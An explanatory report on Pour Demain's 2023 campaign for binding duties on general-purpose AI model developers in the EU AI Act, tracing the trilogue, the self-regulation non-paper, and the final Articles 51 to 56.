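# Pour Demain's campaign for general-purpose AI obligations in the EU AI Act

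## Pour Demain and the EU negotiations on AI models before November 2023

Pour Demain is a non-profit Swiss think tank that works on AI policy in Switzerland and Brussels. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, Pour Demain wanted it to impose binding duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. It intervened publicly late in the negotiations, on 29 November 2023, when Marti and Mayencourt (2023) warned in *Artificial intelligence* that the Act could fail shortly before its adoption because Germany and France had backed away from a long-negotiated consensus. David Marti managed Pour Demain's AI programme, and Nicolas Mayencourt ran a cybersecurity company in Bern.

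The dispute concerned models such as GPT-4, which one company trains and thousands of others build into their products. The Act's first draft placed its duties on whoever sold a product for a risky use. The institutions disagreed until the end of the negotiations about whether the developer of the underlying model should also have duties, and how heavy those duties should be. On 1 December 2023, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, wrote that the European Parliament considered requirements necessary, the Commission had proposed two tiers of them, and the member states disagreed among themselves.

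### The organisation

In *Monitoring artificial intelligence*, a 2022 white paper by Reatch and Pour Demain, Pour Demain called itself a "non-profit association" that promotes science-based policy for present and future generations. It named pandemics, climate change and new technologies as its subjects. The white paper lists three people from Pour Demain: Marti, coordinator Patrick Stadler and team member Max Lauber. Marti studied physics, data science and technology policy, and had worked at the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment and for a renewable energy company, according to Weblaw's *David Marti*.

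Jimmy Farrell, listed as EU AI Policy Co-Lead in Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*, is the best-documented member of Pour Demain's EU staff. He previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the internal market committee, one of the two committees that led Parliament's work on it. The date he joined Pour Demain is not public, so his experience is not evidence of what the group did in 2023. Pour Demain also works on biosecurity in Brussels and co-wrote Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*.

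Pour Demain's founding year, budget and funders remain unconfirmed, as do the opening date and legal form of its Brussels branch. Such facts often appear in the EU Transparency Register, which the register's *Guidelines* describe as a public database of those who try to influence EU policy and legislation. No entry for Pour Demain has been found, though one may well exist, and it is not yet clear who paid for the group's work on the Act.

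### A law built around intended use

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very large and varied data so that it can do many tasks and others can adapt it to more. The same model can draft emails, write software, answer a patient's questions or rank job applicants. Researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in 2021. It was the dominant term in the 2023 debate, but the final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead.

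The Commission's proposal of April 2021 followed the logic of European product safety law, in which a product's intended purpose decides how strict the rules are. It banned a few uses and classed others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the running of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment before selling their systems. The proposal set light transparency duties or none for most other systems.

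A foundation model has no single intended purpose, so its developer would have had no obligations under this scheme just for releasing it. The duties would have fallen on companies that built high-risk systems with the model. A small firm that used someone else's model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen and for behaviour it could not change by retraining the model. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, traces the later conflict to this gap in the 2021 text.

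The member states tried to close the gap first. In May 2022 the French presidency of the Council, where national governments sit, proposed a definition of general-purpose AI systems that also covered open-source software, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported. The Czech presidency that followed went further and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), proposed that high-risk general-purpose AI should meet all the obligations of high-risk systems.

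The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It required the developer of a general-purpose system that others might put to a high-risk use to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would adapt later by a separate legal act. The developer also had to give companies building on the system the information they needed to comply. But Article 4c exempted the developer from these obligations if it excluded every high-risk use in its instructions and did so in good faith. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), a set of recommendations from a workshop of academics and civil society groups, calls this clause "a dangerous loophole" that lawmakers should delete. The criticism is reasonable, because a developer could easily add such an exclusion to its terms of use. The small firm with the hiring tool would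 then have been in the same position as under the 2021 draft.

Parliament took another route in its position of 14 June 2023. It wrote the term "foundation model" into the text and added an Article 28b, which applied to every such model whatever its eventual use. Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document those that remained;
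- use only training data that had gone through suitable checks, for instance for bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability and cybersecurity throughout its development, with independent experts among the possible means;
- limit its energy use;
- write documentation and instructions for the companies building on it, and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, also had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. This was by far the most demanding draft for model developers, and it made no allowance for size, so a university's modest language model fell under the same article as GPT-4. The workshop participants, though sympathetic, complained that "foundation model" overlapped with "general purpose AI", which Parliament had defined separately, and that it was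 unclear what counted as a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data.

### The trilogue and the tiered approach

Parliament and the Council must pass an EU law in identical words. When their versions differ, they usually settle the text in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings between Parliament's lead members on the file, the Council presidency acting for the member states, and the Commission. Politicians meet every few weeks to decide the hard points, and officials hold technical meetings in between to turn the results into legal wording. The presidency has to go back to the governments' ambassadors in Brussels for a mandate to make concessions, and both institutions still have to vote after a deal, as Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) explains.

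An outside group does not take part in trilogue meetings. Its best chances to influence a law come earlier, during the Commission's public consultations, while members of Parliament are tabling amendments, and while national ministries are settling their positions for the Council. Once the trilogue has begun, a group can still send proposals to the negotiators between rounds, lobby a government before the ambassadors meet, or write in the press. A Swiss association is at a disadvantage because Switzerland has no vote in the Council and elects no members of Parliament.

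Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023 and looked for a middle way between the two positions. It set out its plan in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October to the ambassadors marked for restricted circulation. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, soon obtained the note and reported on its possible compromises.

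The clearest public description of the plan comes from opponents of its central feature. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an association of European AI companies and three developers, among them Germany's Aleph Alpha, set out three tiers:

| Tier | Models or systems covered | What the plan involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All foundation models | Documentation of the model and its training, evaluation on benchmarks, and records of internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
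| 2 | "Very capable" foundation models, identified by the computing power used in training | Additional duties, including red-teaming by vetted outside testers |
| 3 | General-purpose systems in wide use, identified by their number of business or private users | Specific duties for systems at that scale |

The tiers answered the objection that Article 28b treated small and large developers alike, but they raised the problem of where to draw the line. The presidency proposed to measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer, while admitting that no accepted definition of a very capable model existed. The Forum replied that the amount of computation had no bearing on a model's risk and no correlation with its capabilities. That goes too far, because research on scaling had shown by 2020 that language models improve quite predictably as developers use more computation to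 train them, which makes the figure a rough but usable sign of capability. The statement also ties the measure to ordinary processors and not to graphics chips, although developers train large models on graphics chips and similar hardware. The companies argued more convincingly that any fixed number would need constant updating and would invite evasion.

They accepted regulation in principle, and their alternative was to sort models by openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would only have to meet a basic set of obligations that applied to everyone. Developers of closed models would also face outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. European companies that favoured open models stood to gain from this division, which would have exempted even a very capable model from the red-teaming and audits once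 its developer had published it.

Google (2023) also addressed the tiers in an October paper. It accepted that the Act should name the new risks of foundation models as something to address, but wanted to leave the details to voluntary codes or similar forums, including the tests for which models the rules would cover.

Morgan Lewis reported that on 24 October the negotiators agreed wording on when a system counts as high-risk. They did not finish the rules on foundation models, though a deal on the tiered approach seemed within reach, according to Taylor Wessing.

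### Pour Demain's work up to the autumn of 2023

Civil society groups, as well as companies, wrote to the negotiators. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, issued recommendations for the trilogue in July, with a chapter on general-purpose AI. The AlgorithmWatch paper followed in September and a briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, in October. AlgorithmWatch does not name Pour Demain among the workshop participants. There is no public evidence that Pour Demain answered a Commission consultation on the Act, sent proposals to the trilogue or held an event on the EU negotiations before November 2023. It may still have taken part through private meetings, which leave few public records.

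Its documented work in those years concerned Switzerland. The 2022 white paper came out of a workshop that Pour Demain held during the Swiss parliament's summer session with the Franxini Project, an initiative of the think tank Reatch that brings scientists and politicians together. Members of the National Council, the lower house, took part alongside civil servants, researchers and business people. Reatch and Pour Demain argued that legislators could hardly keep track of a field moving so fast, and that the federal government should therefore observe it directly. They proposed two pilot projects:

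- The first would measure the use of AI in one area of critical infrastructure. Their example was a sample survey of image-recognition software in Swiss hospitals, drawing on existing data such as patents and publications, and on questionnaires where those fell short.
- The second, which they called meta-monitoring, would work out which other areas most needed watching and by what methods. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and weapons were among the candidates.

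Universities would carry out the projects, but a public authority would commission them so that policymakers set the questions and the state did not come to depend on outside experts. The proposal would have placed no obligations on model developers. Reatch and Pour Demain said explicitly that they were not seeking more access to company information than an ordinary customer gets, and they mentioned EU law only as a possible source for a definition of AI. On 14 November 2022, Marti and his co-author at Reatch, Luca Schaufelberger, argued in the newspaper *NZZ* for more insight into AI.

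In 2023 Pour Demain published a study of AI in Swiss critical infrastructure, for which it interviewed experts from 38 organisations. According to the summary in Pour Demain's *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, people in the energy and health sectors expected rapid adoption but were unsure who would be liable for an automated decision. They also lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates that their industries have for other technologies. Although the summary does not make the connection, this finding is somewhat relevant to the debate in Brussels, because a hospital that cannot evaluate a system itself has to rely on testing by its supplier or the supplier's supplier.

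The closest document to a coalition letter from this period is also Swiss. It is a list of demands on AI and automated decision-making, drawn up by the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) and signed by Pour Demain, AlgorithmWatch CH, CH++ and opendata.ch. The file dates from November 2023. The demands, which include Swiss investment in research on explainable, trustworthy and environmentally sustainable AI, are addressed to Switzerland, not to the EU's negotiators.

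### The talks break down

According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the presidency proposed on 7 November that the Commission alone should enforce certain duties on foundation models. The Commission would be able to open investigations on its own initiative and demand access to a model. The plan included adversarial testing for models in the upper tier, now called "high-impact" models. Euractiv reported that Parliament's negotiators were meanwhile suggesting criteria for deciding which models belonged in that tier.

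Opposition had been growing inside the Council. Bareis (2023) writes that the talks reached deadlock on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models. Three days later, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that negotiators had called off the technical talks, with the Council and Parliament far apart. Officials planned to try again on 14 November, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

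The Council presidency could not simply outvote Germany, France and Italy. Four or more governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. The three countries have close to half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more state, of any size. Their governments went on to propose self-regulation instead of statutory duties. The last scheduled political trilogue was on 6 December, and European Parliament elections were due the following June.

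## Pour Demain's case against self-regulation in November 2023

France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative on 18 November 2023, eleven days before Marti and Mayencourt published their warning. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* was a non-paper, an informal position document that governments share during negotiations. The three governments said they welcomed the AI Act but wanted it to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, and they opposed statutory duties on foundation models.

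### What the three governments proposed

The governments distinguished foundation models from general-purpose AI systems that are available for specific applications. In their view, the Act could regulate the systems, but for the models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". These codes could follow the principles that the G7 countries were developing in their Hiroshima process.

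The mandatory part was a model card, a sheet of technical information that developers would have to make available for each model. In line with industry practice, the card might list the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, known limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied them. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

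No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches, the EU "could" set up a sanctions system after an observation period of unstated length and an impact assessment. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* summarised the plan as sanctions only after repeated breaches, but the governments did not commit to sanctions even then.

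Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, dismissed this as lofty principles with no external check and no way to punish anyone. That is a little unfair, since the governance body could have checked the cards and being publicly named puts some pressure on a company. The more serious weakness is that the governments required disclosure but set no minimum standard for the testing behind it. A company that had tested its model poorly and said so on the card would apparently have complied.

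Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that one way to unblock the talks might be to leave the matter to a future AI council and to implementing acts (detailed rules adopted later under a law). He added that he did not want to delegate the matter.

### The arguments for leaving models out

The governments' main argument was that harm arises from how a model is used. A model is harmless when it drafts a birthday greeting but can keep someone from getting a job when it ranks applicants. The Act already covered the second use, and duties on the model would add costs to both. Google similarly argued in its October paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, that a less capable model may be more dangerous than a more capable one if somebody uses it in a high-risk area.

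This view had support beyond the companies affected. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the Commission's original proposal, criticised the Act's provisions on general-purpose models after leaving the Commission. ECIPE's *Should the EU pause its AI Act* describes his criticism but argues that the Act's problems go well beyond those provisions.

The governments also objected to "un-tested norms". Nobody had yet shown which duties would make a foundation model safer, and laws are slow to change, whereas codes and technical standards can be updated as research advances. Google argued that if legislators had already fixed specific methods for measuring capability, those methods would have been out of date by then. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to avoid a statutory duty to test, because a law can impose the duty and leave the method to standards,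 as EU product law often does.

Industry associations made the economic case in DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement of 23 November with 33 signatories. They pointed out that only 8 per cent of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75 per cent for 2030. Barely 3 per cent of the world's AI "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, came from the EU. The associations wrote that new developers of foundation models were emerging in Europe, and that regulation might put them out of business before they could grow, or drive them abroad. The best-known were Aleph Alpha and Mistral, a French company founded that year. A fixed cost for documentation and outside testing is a greater burden for a start-up than for Google.

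The associations also cited a compliance cost of well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees. That figure is for placing one AI-enabled product on the market, so it applies to firms that sell applications and is of little use for estimating the cost of training a model under the proposed rules. Such firms might even have spent less on compliance if model developers had been required to test and document their models first.

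The presidency's tiers should have eased the worry about small developers, but the three governments rejected them. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, an earlier idea was to make the code of conduct binding only on major providers, most of them American. The governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. A light duty on everyone avoided both problems, but it meant the largest developers had no more obligations than the smallest.

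The remaining objection was technical. The associations wrote that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". Google argued more carefully, accepting that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but only if their design, training method and data stay the same. It named Mistral 7B as a small model that performed surprisingly well. It also gave the example of two models trained with equal computation, which a computing threshold would treat alike even if one developer checked its data and tested for safety throughout and the other did neither.

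Google's hypothetical is less damaging than it looks, because a threshold only has to select models for closer examination, which can then show whether the developer was careful. The example of Mistral 7B is more troubling, because a threshold could miss a capable small model altogether. Google itself proposed sorting models by their performance in tests, so it evidently thought capability was measurable in principle, though it conceded that nobody had yet established the benchmarks.

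### The article by Marti and Mayencourt

Marti and Mayencourt replied in Table.Media, a German publisher of policy briefings, on Wednesday 29 November. Their article appears to be available only in English. Davies reported for Euronews, in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, that the member states' ambassadors were due to discuss the first part of a revised negotiating mandate that Wednesday and the part on foundation models that Friday.

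The two authors conceded that the Act was imperfect but warned against letting it fail. They wrote that Germany and France had given way "under pressure from individual domestic AI companies" and that both governments believed the negotiated consensus could inhibit innovation.

Others also feared that the law might collapse. Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote on 27 November that the change of course could endanger the entire Act. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, published in *Fortune* the same day, Meyer (2023) described the Act as faltering. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, was calmer. He told GZERO Media that agreement by 6 December was unlikely, but that both sides still had a strong political will to compromise before the European elections in June. By then, talks had resumed on a Commission text that kept the tiers but weakened the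 duties. The law could still have failed, but it was probably more likely to be delayed or weakened.

The charge about domestic companies is plausible but hard to prove. Taylor Wessing gave the same explanation, and Bareis named Aleph Alpha and Mistral as the source of the pressure. Agence Europe's *Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act*, from early 2024, reported that the French and German governments feared strict rules would hurt their national AI champions. But a government can have that fear without being lobbied, and none of these accounts describes a specific meeting or request that changed a minister's mind.

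Referring to "individual" companies may also be too narrow. Table.Media reported on 17 November, the day before the non-paper, that the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had also written to the negotiators against two-tier rules. A joint letter to the negotiators published by CIP (2023), the Portuguese business confederation, also raised concerns about the options for foundation models. RightsTech's *EU AI Act* (2023) noted a rival explanation, which blamed intense lobbying by American technology companies in Brussels and the national capitals. It cited figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that placed Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the five biggest spenders on such lobbying that year. The two explanations are compatible, since American and European developers both stood to gain from lighter duties.

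Others also made this case to Table.Media's readers. Five days earlier, the outlet had interviewed Daniel Privitera, head of the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), who wanted strict rules for the strongest models only. He argued that Europe would harm itself by letting developers in the United States write their own rules. His position addressed the worry about Mistral and Aleph Alpha more directly than a general defence of regulation could. On 30 November, Table.Media reported that Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation.

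### The comparison with medicines

Marti and Mayencourt used the pharmaceutical industry to show how regulation can work in a high-risk field. The article's public summary names the example without spelling out the reasoning. An argument of this kind needs roughly the following steps:

1. A medicine can seriously harm many people, and patients cannot judge its safety for themselves.
2. The law therefore makes the manufacturer test it before sale and has an independent authority review the results.
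3. Companies go on developing new medicines under these rules.
4. Foundation models resemble medicines in the respects that matter, so binding duties on their developers are justified and need not stop innovation.

The point about harm and ignorance applies well here. Companies that build on someone else's model, like the small firm with the hiring tool, can hardly judge it for themselves, much as a patient could hardly test a drug at home. A fault in the model can also spread to every product that uses it. Bareis argued that the non-paper would have shifted the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that adapt their models.

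Testing before release also makes sense for some properties of a model. A developer can find out, before anyone builds a product with it, whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, help write malicious code or repeat private information from its training data. These dangers do not depend on a particular application, and the developer is best placed to retrain the model. Similarly, phase I drug trials establish what doses people tolerate before later trials test whether the drug works. The three governments hardly disputed the value of such tests, since they listed red-teaming among the contents of a model card. Google itself compared them to crash tests for cars. The disagreement was about whether the law should compel developers to test and to let outsiders check the results.

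The comparison is imperfect because a foundation model has many more uses than a drug. A drug trial tests a substance at set doses in patients with a particular condition, and the regulator approves it for that condition if the benefits outweigh the risks. A foundation model may be good enough for drafting letters but unacceptable for deciding which patients a hospital treats first, so no single trial can settle whether it is safe. On this point medicines law arguably supports the three governments' position, because the closest counterpart of an approved treatment is the finished hiring tool or diagnostic system, which the Act already regulated.

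A reasonable reply is that EU law also sets manufacturing standards for active ingredients, which one company often makes and others turn into medicines. Those standards apply in addition to the approval of the finished medicine, and duties on models could similarly apply alongside those on high-risk systems.

AI developers in 2023 also had no agreed trials. Google wrote that there were no settled standards for how much access outside testers should get, which weaknesses they should look for or how they should disclose what they found. It also doubted that there were enough qualified people to do the testing. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, but developers update their models, customers retrain them for their own purposes, and users may be able to remove the safety filters from a published model. People also look for ways around a model's safeguards. Passing a test before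 release is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug.

Still, a legal duty can come before the methods are settled. In 1962 the United States began to require drug makers to prove effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, but its regulator did not define such studies in detail until 1970. This precedent supports a duty to test AI models for dangers that do not depend on how they are used, with methods that regulators can revise, but not a single approval covering everything a model might do.

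The claim about innovation is the hardest to judge. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) draws the same lesson from medicines and aviation, and calls thoughtful regulation the foundation of innovation. It presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear. But the drug industry's success is weak evidence about small AI developers. Drug trials are slow and expensive, many small biotechnology firms sell their discoveries to large ones, and patents help successful companies recover their costs. Mistral, which gave models away, could not count on similar protection.

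However, the duties under discussion in Brussels were far lighter than drug approval. Neither Parliament nor the Spanish presidency proposed that an authority license each model before release. The comparison made the Act sound stricter than it was, which was risky in an argument with governments that already worried about burdens on their companies.

### The open letters

Researchers and civil society groups sent several letters defending the rules that month. There is no public evidence that Pour Demain signed any of them.

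*Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), which the AI4People Institute addressed to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz on 26 November, is the one letter with a complete public list of signatories. The Brussels institute asked for quick approval of the Act and rejected self-regulation. Pour Demain is not on the list, and neither Marti nor Mayencourt signed individually.

Two days later, AI experts wrote to the German government. Bareis quotes their warning that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure" if it no longer covered foundation models. The letter's organiser and signatories are unconfirmed, so whether Pour Demain took part is unknown.

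Euractiv covered a letter from researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations backing the Spanish presidency's approach. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group that signed the letter, quotes from it in *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. The signatories called the presidency's proposal a balanced refinement of Parliament's position. They also urged the negotiators to resist lobbying by large technology companies, according to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), a summary dated 29 November, the same day as Marti and Mayencourt's article. Pour Demain would have fitted well among the signatories, but the organiser and the full list of signatories are unconfirmed here too.

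The same gaps remain for an open letter on the website of TU Wien CAIML, an AI centre at Vienna's technical university. Its signatories argued that self-regulation had failed with social media and would fail with AI for the same reasons.

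## The final AI Act rules and Pour Demain's influence on them

One week after Marti and Mayencourt published their warning, the negotiators met for the last scheduled trilogue and settled the rules for AI models in its first session. That session began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and lasted 22 hours, according to Agence Europe. After a break, the negotiators spent Friday on banned practices and national security, and reached a provisional agreement on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

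All developers of foundation models would have binding duties, and developers of the most powerful models would have more. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead, and these were kept to help developers comply. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" on this point, while the Council had the upper hand on Friday.

Parliament had won on the principle, but the tiers came from the Spanish presidency and the Commission. On 7 December, during the talks, the law professor Philipp Hacker told a press briefing that the compromise was presumably based on a Spanish proposal of 28 November, according to a transcript by the Science Media Center (2023). Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* noted that the presidency was still adjusting its plan for the ambassadors' meeting of 1 December and that France,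 Germany and Italy still did not support it.

Industry was unhappy with the result. DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, asked "at what cost" the deal had come and complained of a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" (DIGITALEUROPE, 2023). But two parliamentary committees had already agreed duties for these models on 11 May, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) reported. Hacker's *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) called the agreement extremely important but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open-source software.

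### Approval by the member states

The governments still had to approve the deal, and for eight weeks it was unclear whether they would. Within days, Emmanuel Macron publicly criticised its rules on foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported on 29 January that in Germany's governing coalition, the Social Democrats and Greens supported the compromise, while the liberal FDP resisted it, particularly in Volker Wissing's digital ministry. The ministries could not agree, so the Chancellery intervened. Table.Media added that many people in business and civil society preferred a law with weak points to no law.

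Germany then announced its support, which largely decided the matter. France and Italy together have about 28 per cent of the EU's population. To block the Act without Germany, they would have needed at least two more governments and another 7 per cent of the population. The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, which dispelled fears that the three governments could still stop the law, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament adopted it on 13 March. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on models applied from 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

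Pour Demain's only other known publication from these weeks is the list of Swiss demands, dated 30 November, the day after the article. Pour Demain is not known to have reacted publicly to the December deal. KIRA, the Berlin think tank whose head had argued for strict rules in Table.Media, responded to the deal in the same outlet. *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (Fox, 2023) called the deal the right step but said it had gaps.

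### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 gives every developer of a general-purpose AI model, as the final Act calls a foundation model, four duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
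- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training.

Article 53 requires much less than Parliament had wanted in Article 28b. A developer has to describe its training data and tests, but it does not have to test to any particular standard. The small firm with the hiring tool is now legally entitled to documentation from the developer, although it still has to make its own product comply with the high-risk rules.

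### Models with systemic risk

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. The Spanish presidency had already used the term "systemic risk" in its definition of "high-impact" models. AlgorithmWatch criticised that definition because phrases such as "well above the average" left developers unsure whether they were covered.

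Article 51 partly addresses this problem with a compute threshold. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. This figure is the total used in training. Agence Europe's report on the deal wrongly described it as a computing speed.

A common estimate of the total is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

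where a token is a word or part of a word. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate gives:

| Parameters | Calculation | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
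| 400 billion | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

With that much data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model, such as Google's example, Mistral 7B, would need roughly 240 trillion tokens. The estimate works best for models that use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some parameters per token, only the active ones are counted.

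The threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It then considers criteria such as test results, the quality of the training data and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

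These provisions partly meet Google's objection that a threshold could miss a capable small model, provided that the Commission notices the model and acts. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, criticises the thresholds as one-dimensional and as a significant shift away from technological neutrality. Without a number, however, developers would have only the verbal definition, and Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. With the number, most developers can at least tell that they can probably ignore Article 55.

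That article adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

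Article 55 requires a developer to carry out adversarial testing but not to hire outside testers, which the presidency's October plan would have required. No authority approves the model before release. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand documents or evaluate a model itself, with independent experts if it wants them.

### Codes of practice and fines

Articles 53 and 55 don't specify how much testing or detail is enough. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps developers to draw up codes of practice that fill in the detail, and may involve national authorities, researchers, civil society groups and companies that use the models. A developer can rely on a code to show that it meets its duties until the EU has formal technical standards. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. If a code is late or inadequate, the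 Commission can set common rules itself.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, withholds information or refuses access to a model. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

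### What the three governments gained

France, Germany and Italy lost on their main demand, since the Act imposes statutory duties on model providers and backs them with fines, but they achieved much of what they had wanted through that demand.

Article 53 resembles the governments' model card more than it resembles Parliament's Article 28b. In one respect it requires even less public disclosure, because developers have to publish only the summary of training content, while the technical documentation goes to the authorities and business customers. The codes moved much of the practical detail out of the statute, as the governments had wanted when they objected to untested norms. The Act also slightly resembles their plan for a period without sanctions, since the duties applied from August 2025 but the Commission could not impose fines under Article 101 until a year later.

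Developers of open-source models gained a partial exemption. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, the developer does not have to draw up documentation for authorities or for companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would still have to comply with Article 55 if it published the model. The exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly. The European AI Forum had wanted the Act to divide models by openness instead of computing power.

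The high threshold probably helped European companies more than the exemption did. In December 2023 no European developer was known to have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, so at first the stricter tier applied mainly to American companies. That was close to the earlier idea of binding only the major providers, which the three governments had rejected. *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a University of Vienna master's thesis (Haziyev, 2025), attributes the tiered framework partly to disputes between France and Germany over the scope of the rules. Both governments shaped the negotiations, but Spain had proposed tiers a month before they circulated their joint paper.

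### Pour Demain's requests and the adopted text

Marti and Mayencourt's article contains few specific requests. They wanted the EU to pass the Act and keep the negotiated consensus, and they cited medicines as a model of successful regulation. The Swiss list is more detailed, but its signatories were addressing Switzerland. They thought adopting the EU Act there would bring important protections but solve only part of the problem, because the EU had designed it to harmonise its own internal market. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Zivilgesellschaftliche Grundsatzforderungen zur Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz und automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen* (2023) does not mention foundation models. The last five rows of the table therefore compare the Act with Pour Demain's general preferences, not with requests to the EU.

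| Request | Where Pour Demain made it | The adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the Act | November article | In force since August 2024 | Met |
| Keep the consensus on regulating models | November article | Binding duties for all developers, though most have fewer than Parliament wanted | Partly met |
| Learn from the regulation of medicines | November article | Compulsory testing for the most capable models, but no independent approval before release | Partly met |
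| Ban biometric mass surveillance in public places | Swiss list | Ban on live biometric identification by police, with exceptions | Partly met |
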